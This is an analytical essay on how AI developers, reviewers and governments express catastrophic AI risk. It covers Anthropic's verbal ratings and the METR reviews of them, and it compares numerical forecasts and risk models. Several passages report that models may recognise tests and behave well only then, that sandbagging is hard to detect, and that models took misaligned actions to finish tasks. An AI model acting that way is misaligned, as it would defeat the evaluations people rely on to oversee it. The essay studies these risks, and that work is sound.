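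Anthropic's summary gives no numerical range for any of these phrases. "Very low" presumably ranks below "very low but not negligible", but readers cannot tell by how much. A risk rated "very low" in the table is "low" in the sentence directly below it, where the company applies that label to all four threats. This imprecision mattered more in August, when the difference between "very low" and "low" became the main news.

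Anthropic gave novel weapons the highest of the four ratings, although it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help either well-resourced groups or novices make them. Perhaps it did so because the potential harm is enormous, or perhaps because it was less sure of its judgement about a threat it calls "inherently uncertain". A minister would respond differently to the two explanations, since better evidence could reduce the uncertainty but would not make the weapons less deadly.

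Anthropic discusses likelihood mainly through conditional examples. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything the models did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 was between these cases because it could complete many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not reliably. A regulator can learn from these examples what to watch for, but has to guess how likely sabotage is at any point between them.

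Anthropic does attach a number to one phrase about severity. It is most concerned about sabotage that causes a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example a proportional increase of 50% or more. A 50% increase in likelihood adds half the catastrophe's original expected harm, whatever its original probability, which helps the company decide which threats deserve attention. It does not show how likely a catastrophe is, since the same proportional increase could raise the probability from 0.2% to 0.3% or from 20% to 30%.

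### The August report's argument

The 186-page August report covers the period to 15 July 2026. In it, Anthropic renamed the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment means a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Anthropic also set out its reasoning far more formally than before, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) criticizes the report's "formal risk-decomposition prose".

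The argument concerns the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards have done their work. In simplified form, it has three factors:

expected harm = probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic rates catastrophic risk in words where an engineer would give a number or a range. The headings of its main claims show which words it uses.

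| Source of harm | Probability or expected harm | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is "low" | Catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Expected harm is "low" | Catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour | "Very unlikely" | Catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
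| Misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Risk is "low" | No separate claim |

This improves on a bare rating because a critic can accept one claim and attack another. But the headings give no ranges for the words, and the vagueness grows when a reader multiplies them. For the pervasive kind of misalignment, an American intelligence analyst would read "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%. No official scale defines "somewhat likely to be mitigated", but if it means that safeguards would prevent 50 to 70% of the harm, 30 to 50% would remain. Multiplying the lower ends gives 1.5%, and multiplying the upper ends gives 10%. Another reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and arrive at 0.03 to 0.05%. The wording permits both readings, although the highest of these figures is more than 300 times the lowest.

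The true figure would be even smaller if a misaligned model might never attempt a catastrophe or might fail to cause one. Calling a 10% chance of catastrophe low would be strange, so Anthropic presumably means something much smaller. The reader has to infer this from the overall rating, even though the claims are supposed to support that rating.

Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It judges that experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while evidence about how it trained the current models, and about deliberately adversarial training, makes it only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak lines of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they do not share a flaw. Anthropic lists one possible flaw among the report's limitations: models may recognise tests more often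 than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead researchers about both earlier models and current ones.

The post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* on the forum LessWrong paraphrases part of the argument as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". That is sound reasoning when a search would probably have found the problem. Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of hidden severe misalignment and that tests would reveal it with probability *d*. After clean results, the probability falls to

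*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 10%, tests that catch 90% of cases reduce it to about 1.1%, while tests that catch 30% reduce it only to about 7.2%. The strength of Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on *d*, and the word "unlikely" does not convey the value of *d*. According to the post, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is inherently hard to detect.

### Why misalignment moved from "very low" to "low"

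Anthropic's estimate of the risk had risen gradually before the August change. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February rating used almost the same phrase. In a later report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Anthropic therefore believed the risk had increased before the label changed, and it had to add a clause because the label could not show the increase.

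Webull reports that by August Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, although the company did not think catastrophe was a likely result. Anthropic also accepted that the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low". The new rating of "low" was therefore a judgement about a borderline case, and it may partly reflect caution. A board member who hears only that the rating has gone up cannot tell whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or by a factor of ten. The rating stayed at "low" in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

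The rating for automated R&D also rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but this change attracted less attention. The blog ai.rud.is describes the rating as staying at "low", an easy mistake because the February summary used both terms for the same risk. In this case Anthropic did report its confidence separately, which readers could not have learned from the rating alone. It was less sure than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that the models scored so well that the tests could no longer register improvement.

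The August report also cast doubt on an earlier rating. In February, Anthropic had called the risk from non-novel weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time filters among its safeguards. But from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The February rating therefore relied on a partly false assumption about safeguards, and its readers could not have known this. The analyst in the earlier example, who put the risk at 2% if safeguards held and 20% if they failed, would at least have already had an estimate for safeguard failure.

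### METR's reviews of the R&D and misalignment ratings

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, including two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's reviewers usually ask whether the stated risk is about right and, separately, whether the published evidence supports it. A rating combines these two questions.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February rating that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before automating all of it.

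METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do R&D in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came too late to help an executive decide whether to release the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on private material from the earlier sabotage review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

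The review of the August misalignment rating appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication. The commentator thezvi, in the newsletter *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR's verdict on the February R&D section was similar, so it has twice accepted Anthropic's rating while doubting how the company reached it.

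### A low risk and a threshold that may have been crossed

On 5 November, METR published two further documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company's models were improving.

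Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company plans to have stronger precautions by then. A model could cross this threshold without making a catastrophe likely, so METR's two conclusions are consistent. But a reader may take "low risk" to mean that no warning threshold has been crossed, or take a crossed threshold to mean that disaster is close.

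The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company at 1.1 could also report "less than two".

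Most of the METR team concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a composite score that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

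The figures do not show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, partly because the threshold covers only the speed-up that AI causes. METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If total progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone gives a factor of 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8, which is just below the threshold. If total progress is three times as fast, the same calculation gives 2.6, which is above it. The calculation assumes that the effects of the different causes add up, which they may not.

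Informed observers disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that it appears to have been crossed already. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR's report, it judged that the model did not trigger the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi rejects that decision but notes that METR's latest figures refer to a somewhat stronger internal model. Anthropic had also updated the threshold between its February and August reports, so their answers are not directly comparable.

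METR's evidence also shows how unreliable staff surveys can be. In informal polls, employees said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, because an individual can write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run to finish. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, consistent with its earlier criticism of the February survey.

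METR's numbers all measure the speed of AI progress. Its reviewers describe the chance of a catastrophe in the same words as Anthropic, "low" and "very low". METR has measured one step toward catastrophe, with an uncertainty interval, but nobody has yet published a comparable calculation for the remaining steps.

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check much of the November assessment. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, METR accepts that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

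Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. If the evidence would speed up competitors, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But the company that decides what to withhold also benefits commercially from withholding it.

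Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics also doubt METR's ability to act as a check on Anthropic, because it depends on the company's cooperation for access. In METR's favour, it said publicly that the July models may have crossed a threshold that Anthropic, in its August report, believed they had not reached. Even so, a minister should be less confident in the "low" rating than METR is, because METR has seen the evidence and the minister has not. A layered statement with a single confidence entry would hide that difference.

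The date of the rating also matters. By the time METR agreed in November that risks from the July models were low, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. In the same weeks, according to Mother Jones, Cotra said she would expect AI systems to "very easily overpower human civilization" if a feedback loop of AI improving AI ran its course. Her warning is about systems nobody has built yet, so it does not contradict METR's finding about the July models.

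### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" labels grade what a model can do, though they look like the top of a risk scale. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI applies the levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself.

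Neither label measures how likely the harm is, which also depends on who gets access to the model, what they want and whether the safeguards work. OpenAI could therefore truthfully call a model's capability "High" and the remaining risk low, while Anthropic gave a similar model a single rating of "low". A newspaper that compared "High" with "low" would suggest a large gap between the companies where there might be none.

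Capability levels have the advantage that evaluators can test them, whereas no test can show directly that the probability of a catastrophe is low. For self-improvement, one of OpenAI's criteria for "Critical" is a sustained ability to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic's early-warning line is a twofold speed-up, and evaluators could in principle measure both. But capability is only one input to a decision, and somebody still has to judge what it implies for the people who might be harmed.

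### The European Code of Practice

The European Union asks for both kinds of judgement. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

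Developers who sign the Code commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each risk. They may use almost any format that suits the risk, such as a single word, a cell in a risk matrix, a numerical range or a full probability distribution. One signatory could therefore report "unlikely" and "high impact" while another reported a percentage and a sum in euros, and a regulator might be unable to tell whose model was more dangerous.

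Signatories must also define risk tiers and use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though developers may add risk estimates and other measures. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The Code handles uncertainty through safety margins, so a developer that is unsure of its tests should leave more room below a tier. This is a sensible way to act on low confidence, but an outsider who sees only the margin may not learn how unsure the developer was.

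### American and British government assessments

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, is an earlier benchmark for the United States government. A 2022 law had required the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic and existential risks, estimating likelihood and consequences separately where possible. RAND examined AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

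The risk from AI is harder to estimate than the others in the comparison because AI catastrophes have no base rate, whereas astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date old eruptions. RAND judged that the risk from AI was likely to increase over the coming decade, and it gave particular attention to how AI could worsen other threats, including pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing whether a risk is rising or falling helps a government decide whether to give it more attention. It does not show whether AI deserves more money than pandemics, because a small risk can grow quickly and still be the smaller of the two.

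British officials have gone further in defining their terms, though for a less extreme question. In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber threats, published an assessment of how AI would affect those threats up to 2027. Using the probability yardstick, it judged that AI would "almost certainly" (about 95% or more) make parts of cyber intrusions more effective, and that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" (about 25 to 35%) before 2027.

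People can compare such judgements with events. The Indian Express refers to several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Whether any of them counts as a fully automated advanced attack depends on the definitions of "advanced" and "end-to-end". The same difficulty arose with the minister's briefing line. Even a clear case would not prove the centre wrong, but comparing many judgements with events would build a record of their accuracy. The centre's question is easier to score because it looks only two years ahead and cyberattacks are common, but readers cannot infer the chance of mass death from its answer.

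The table compares the formats. For Anthropic, "words defined" refers to the ratings in its February summary and the headings of its August argument.

| Body | What it rates | Likelihood stated | Severity stated | Confidence stated | Words defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Four threats from its own models | In words, partly through conditional examples | Mostly in words | In the rating for novel weapons | No numerical ranges |
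| Anthropic, August 2026 | The same four areas | In words such as "very unlikely" | As "expected harm", in words | Reduced confidence for automated R&D | No numerical ranges |
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic's R&D rating and its threshold | Risk is "low", and a crossed threshold is "plausible" | No separate entry | Through comments on the evidence | No ranges for risk, but intervals for the speed of progress |
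| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Capabilities of its models | No | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No separate entry | Yes, by capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Four specified risks from the most advanced models | Required, in a format the developer chooses | Required, in a format the developer chooses | Through safety margins | Left to developers |
| RAND, 2024 | AI and five other global hazards | For AI, likely to increase over the coming decade | Harm to civilisation on a global scale | Through discussion of uncertainty | "Catastrophic" and "existential", by law |
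| NCSC, May 2025 | AI's effect on cyber threats to 2027 | Yardstick terms | No figure | No separate entry in the main judgements | Yes, by numerical range |

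## The case for numerical probabilities

Anyone who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" has at least a rough idea of how unlikely it is, and supporters of numerical probabilities think ministers should be given that estimate. They may still want to keep the words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, for example, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recommend adding numerical estimates to verbal descriptions of uncertainty.

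Friedman and colleagues begin with a case from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the heads of the American armed forces to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to invade at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but in their report to Kennedy they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

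The Kennedy story is a better argument against undefined words than against words with defined probability ranges. American intelligence agencies now call a 30% chance "unlikely", which Kennedy would probably have understood. Supporters of numbers therefore also have to show that numbers work better than well-defined words.

### What a number makes possible

Numerical probabilities let readers compare risks. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs reached several hypothetical levels of skill, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A British analyst would call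 both figures a "remote chance", so a briefing that used only that phrase would omit the fivefold increase. With the numbers, a minister can work out that the expected toll rises from about 300 deaths a year to about 1,500, and ask what it would cost to prevent the increase.

Officials can also check a number against a limit. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Officials who are told only that the risk is "low" can't tell whether it exceeds such a limit.

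Other people can also score a numerical forecast once they know what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecast of "quite likely" cannot be scored until someone assigns it a number, and the forecaster can wait for the outcome before doing so. Scoring forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe is much harder, but a forecaster who gives a number still commits to a specific estimate.

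### What forecasters lose by rounding to words

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra detail in a numerical probability is informative. Their data came from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, gave some an hour of training, and each year named the top 2% "superforecasters".

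Friedman and colleagues then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the verbal band it fell into. ICD 203, the American intelligence standard, defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, so a 60% forecast became 67.5%. If the forecasts' extra precision had been arbitrary, this change should not have made the Brier scores worse. They repeated this with seven equal bands, with three bands to represent "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and with two to represent phrases such as "we judge", which imply little more than that a statement is probably true.

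The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on average.

| Forecasters | ICD 203's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy on coarse scales. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be real, but that coarse scales throw away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful people. The largest percentage losses exaggerate the damage, partly because superforecasters' errors were tiny to begin with and partly because a few questions pull up the average. The superforecasters' median loss was 54.7% with three bands and 1.7% with ICD 203.

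These results are strong evidence against a rating with two or three levels, but much weaker evidence against a carefully designed seven-band scale, which reduced the whole group's accuracy by less than 1%. An intelligence agency that already uses ICD 203 well would gain only a little from switching to percentages, unless its analysts are as good as superforecasters.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is probably low, and the evidence on whether precise estimates help is mixed in that range. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' estimates of 14% or less to the middle of a single band, the average score worsened by 85.8%, compared with 1.8% for estimates near even odds. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding slightly improved low estimates at the median, presumably because it corrected some overconfidence. A precise low probability is therefore more useful when it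 comes from a forecaster with a good record.

The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. That is much finer than a scale of "low, medium, high", but it does not show that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average. Training and practice were associated with more precise forecasting, while education and numeracy made little difference once Friedman and colleagues controlled for skill, so officials who dislike numbers could probably learn to use them.

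### The MIT Delphi study's estimates

The MIT Delphi study of 2026 is the broadest attempt to put numbers on AI risks. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among levels of harm, so giving 20 points to the top level meant estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe from that risk within five years. They answered once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

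These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Business as usual, with 95% interval | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
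| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With pragmatic safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment with inequality, but none fell below 5%. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, but the experts as a group could be wrong by much more.

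Numerical probabilities are easy to combine, even when the result is invalid. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall chance in this way. They did not ask for a joint probability, and the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

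### The expert panel and AIRO

The Forecasting Research Institute obtains far lower figures from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

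The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the panel's conditional forecasts. If AI progress is slow, the median expert's probability is 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 5%. A government that expects rapid progress should therefore not plan around the headline 0.3%.

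In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts made by language models. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model estimates the probability of the same events over periods ranging from six months to the end of the century, and the dashboard shows their median estimate.

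The launch forecast for an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The launch forecast is their median, so Opus 5's much lower estimate hardly affected it. The models may also share blind spots, because they come from only two companies.

Language models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, so the institute can update the forecasts often and ask about many levels of harm, including some short of a global disaster. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees including these lower levels as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses, which may tell them something about larger ones.

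The institute trusts the models mainly because of their performance on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability, on which a model matched superforecasters in July 2026. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and uses a program to generate others from databases on subjects such as finance. As Epoch AI points out, the models cannot remember the outcomes from their training data, because the outcomes are still unknown when the models answer. This is good evidence that the models can forecast ordinary events, but only indirect evidence of how well they can forecast a catastrophe in 2050.

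AIRO's conditional forecasts deserve more caution. The institute asks how the risk would change if AI capabilities grew faster than expected, and at launch the models' 2030 probability was 1.42 times as high under that condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The models have probably improved since, but experts at the institute still thought they were worse than top superforecasters.

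### Why one panel's answer is 70 times the other's

The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is 21.5%, about 70 times the expert panel's 0.3%, although both refer to roughly the same date. Much of the difference comes from the questions the researchers asked.

| | MIT Delphi study | Expert panel (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or one of several other extreme harms | Deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years |
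| Period | Late 2025 to late 2030 | By 2030, from mid-2026 |
| Panel | AI risk specialists who rated only their own areas | Experts from industry, academia and policy |
| Form of answer | 100 points over five levels of harm | Probability of one event |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |

The most important difference is probably the event being estimated. Ten per cent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so the panel's threshold for deaths is over 800 times the Delphi study's. The Delphi experts were also told to consider ten kinds of harm and use whichever reached the highest level. The definitions that MIT FutureTech reproduces include a "global breakdown of truth and trust" and a "total surveillance state", so an expert could give points to a catastrophe that involved no deaths.

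The panel's answers to another question support this explanation. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and about a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Together, these imply a probability of roughly 15% by 2031, which is close to many of the Delphi estimates. The comparison is imperfect because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. Still, the answers show that the panel expects serious harm from AI, but that most members doubt it will reach hundreds of millions of people.

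The makeup of the panels probably explains some of the rest. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They could track response rates for two of their recruitment methods, and only 163 of the 826 people invited through those methods completed the survey. Experts may also be most concerned about the risks they have chosen to study.

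The mean and the median of a set of expert estimates can differ widely. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. A minister who wants the typical expert's view needs the median, but one who thinks the tenth expert might be right needs to see the 50% estimate.

The Delphi study's assumption of no new safeguards explains less of the difference, because adding pragmatic safeguards lowered the estimate only from 21.5% to 12%. The question's format may also have raised the Delphi figures. Experts who see five boxes may feel they should put a few points in each, and even one point in the top box means a 1% chance of catastrophe, more than three times the other panel's estimate. Nobody has asked both panels the same question, so the size of each effect is unknown.

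### Building an estimate from its steps

Experts on both panels estimate the probability of the whole catastrophe at once, whereas quantitative risk modellers divide it into steps and estimate the probability of each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the modellers' approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which estimated the chance of a rare disaster from the smaller failures that would have to precede it.

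The invented example of an AI-assisted biological attack shows how the method works. Suppose that a modeller gives these probabilities for the period to the end of 2031:

1. A capable group tries to make a dangerous pathogen with AI's help: 20%.
2. If it tries, it succeeds in making and releasing the pathogen: 10%.
3. If it releases the pathogen, at least one million people die: 10%.

The probability of the whole chain is 20% × 10% × 10% = 0.2%. If better screening of DNA orders cut the second step from 10% to 2%, the total would fall to 0.04%. A regulator can use such calculations to see which safeguard would reduce the risk most, even if the total is uncertain.

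The modeller is unsure of all these numbers and so replaces each with a distribution. Suppose the modeller is 90% sure that each probability is no more than three times higher or lower than the estimate. A computer draws one value for each step and multiplies them. One run might give 30% × 6% × 20% = 0.36%, and another 12% × 15% × 4% = 0.07%. Repeating this many thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution for the probability of the whole chain.

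If the steps are independent and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results lie between about 0.03% and 1.3%. The median is still 0.2%, but the mean is almost 0.4% because the high results lie much further from the median than the low ones. The mean is the better single number for a minister weighing expected deaths.

Researchers have already applied the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues start from historical data on attacks, then estimate how much AI adds by asking experts what a model's test scores imply for each step. In some scenarios AI mainly lets attackers do more, and in others it lets them work faster or lets less skilled people take part.

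### What risk modellers have not solved

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the remaining problems. One is that most current models assume the steps are independent, usually without good reason. In the biological example, an AI model that is better than expected would make groups more likely to try and more likely to succeed. If all three uncertain quantities rose and fell together, the 90% range would widen from 0.03–1.3% to about 0.007–5.4%. Modellers could estimate the correlations instead, but a model with ten parameters has 45 pairwise correlations.

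The data are also poor. Benchmarks can show that an AI model has a capability, but not how often anyone will use it to cause harm. Incident records seldom show whether AI contributed. To measure what AI adds, researchers also need to compare against attacks carried out without it, which will become harder to observe as AI becomes part of ordinary work.

Modellers also disagree about how to represent the path from capability to harm. Some prefer chains of steps like the one above. Others use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These handle dependence between events better, but standard ones cannot contain loops, so they are a poor fit for modelling AI that speeds up AI research.

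A risk model includes only the scenarios its builders thought of, but AI systems can fail in ways nobody has listed. The model's estimate of total risk may therefore be too low even if every step is correct. Testing the model against past incidents would help, but sources often disagree about how much damage those incidents did. For now, a risk model is probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for giving a minister an estimate of the total risk.

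### From a range to a curve

A single probability refers to one level of harm, but a minister may care about several. Forecasters can convey more by giving probabilities for a range of outcomes. For example, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Anyone can check these forecasts when the FBI publishes its total for that year.

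A harm-exceedance curve extends this to every level of harm. For each amount *x*, it gives the probability that the harm *H* reaches at least that amount within the period:

*E*(*x*) = *P*(*H* ≥ *x*).

The curve can never rise as *x* increases, because any event that kills at least a million people also kills at least a thousand. To get the curve from a simulation, the modeller only has to calculate the share of runs in which the harm reaches each level. The Delphi answers also provide a rough version. For example, someone who gave 30 points to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic" was estimating a 50% chance of at least severe harm.

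In the biological example, the middle values of the first two steps give a 2% chance that a group releases a pathogen. Replacing the third step with several possible death tolls, again using invented figures, gives four points on the curve.

| Deaths | Chance if the pathogen is released | Overall chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| At least 100,000 | 25% | 0.5% |
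| At least 1 million | 10% | 0.2% |
| At least 100 million | 1% | 0.02% |

The table implies at least 22,000 expected deaths, about 90% of them from the last row. A briefing that gave only the 0.2% chance of a million deaths would leave out most of the expected harm. The modeller can also draw a higher and a lower curve around the central one to show how uncertain the estimates are.

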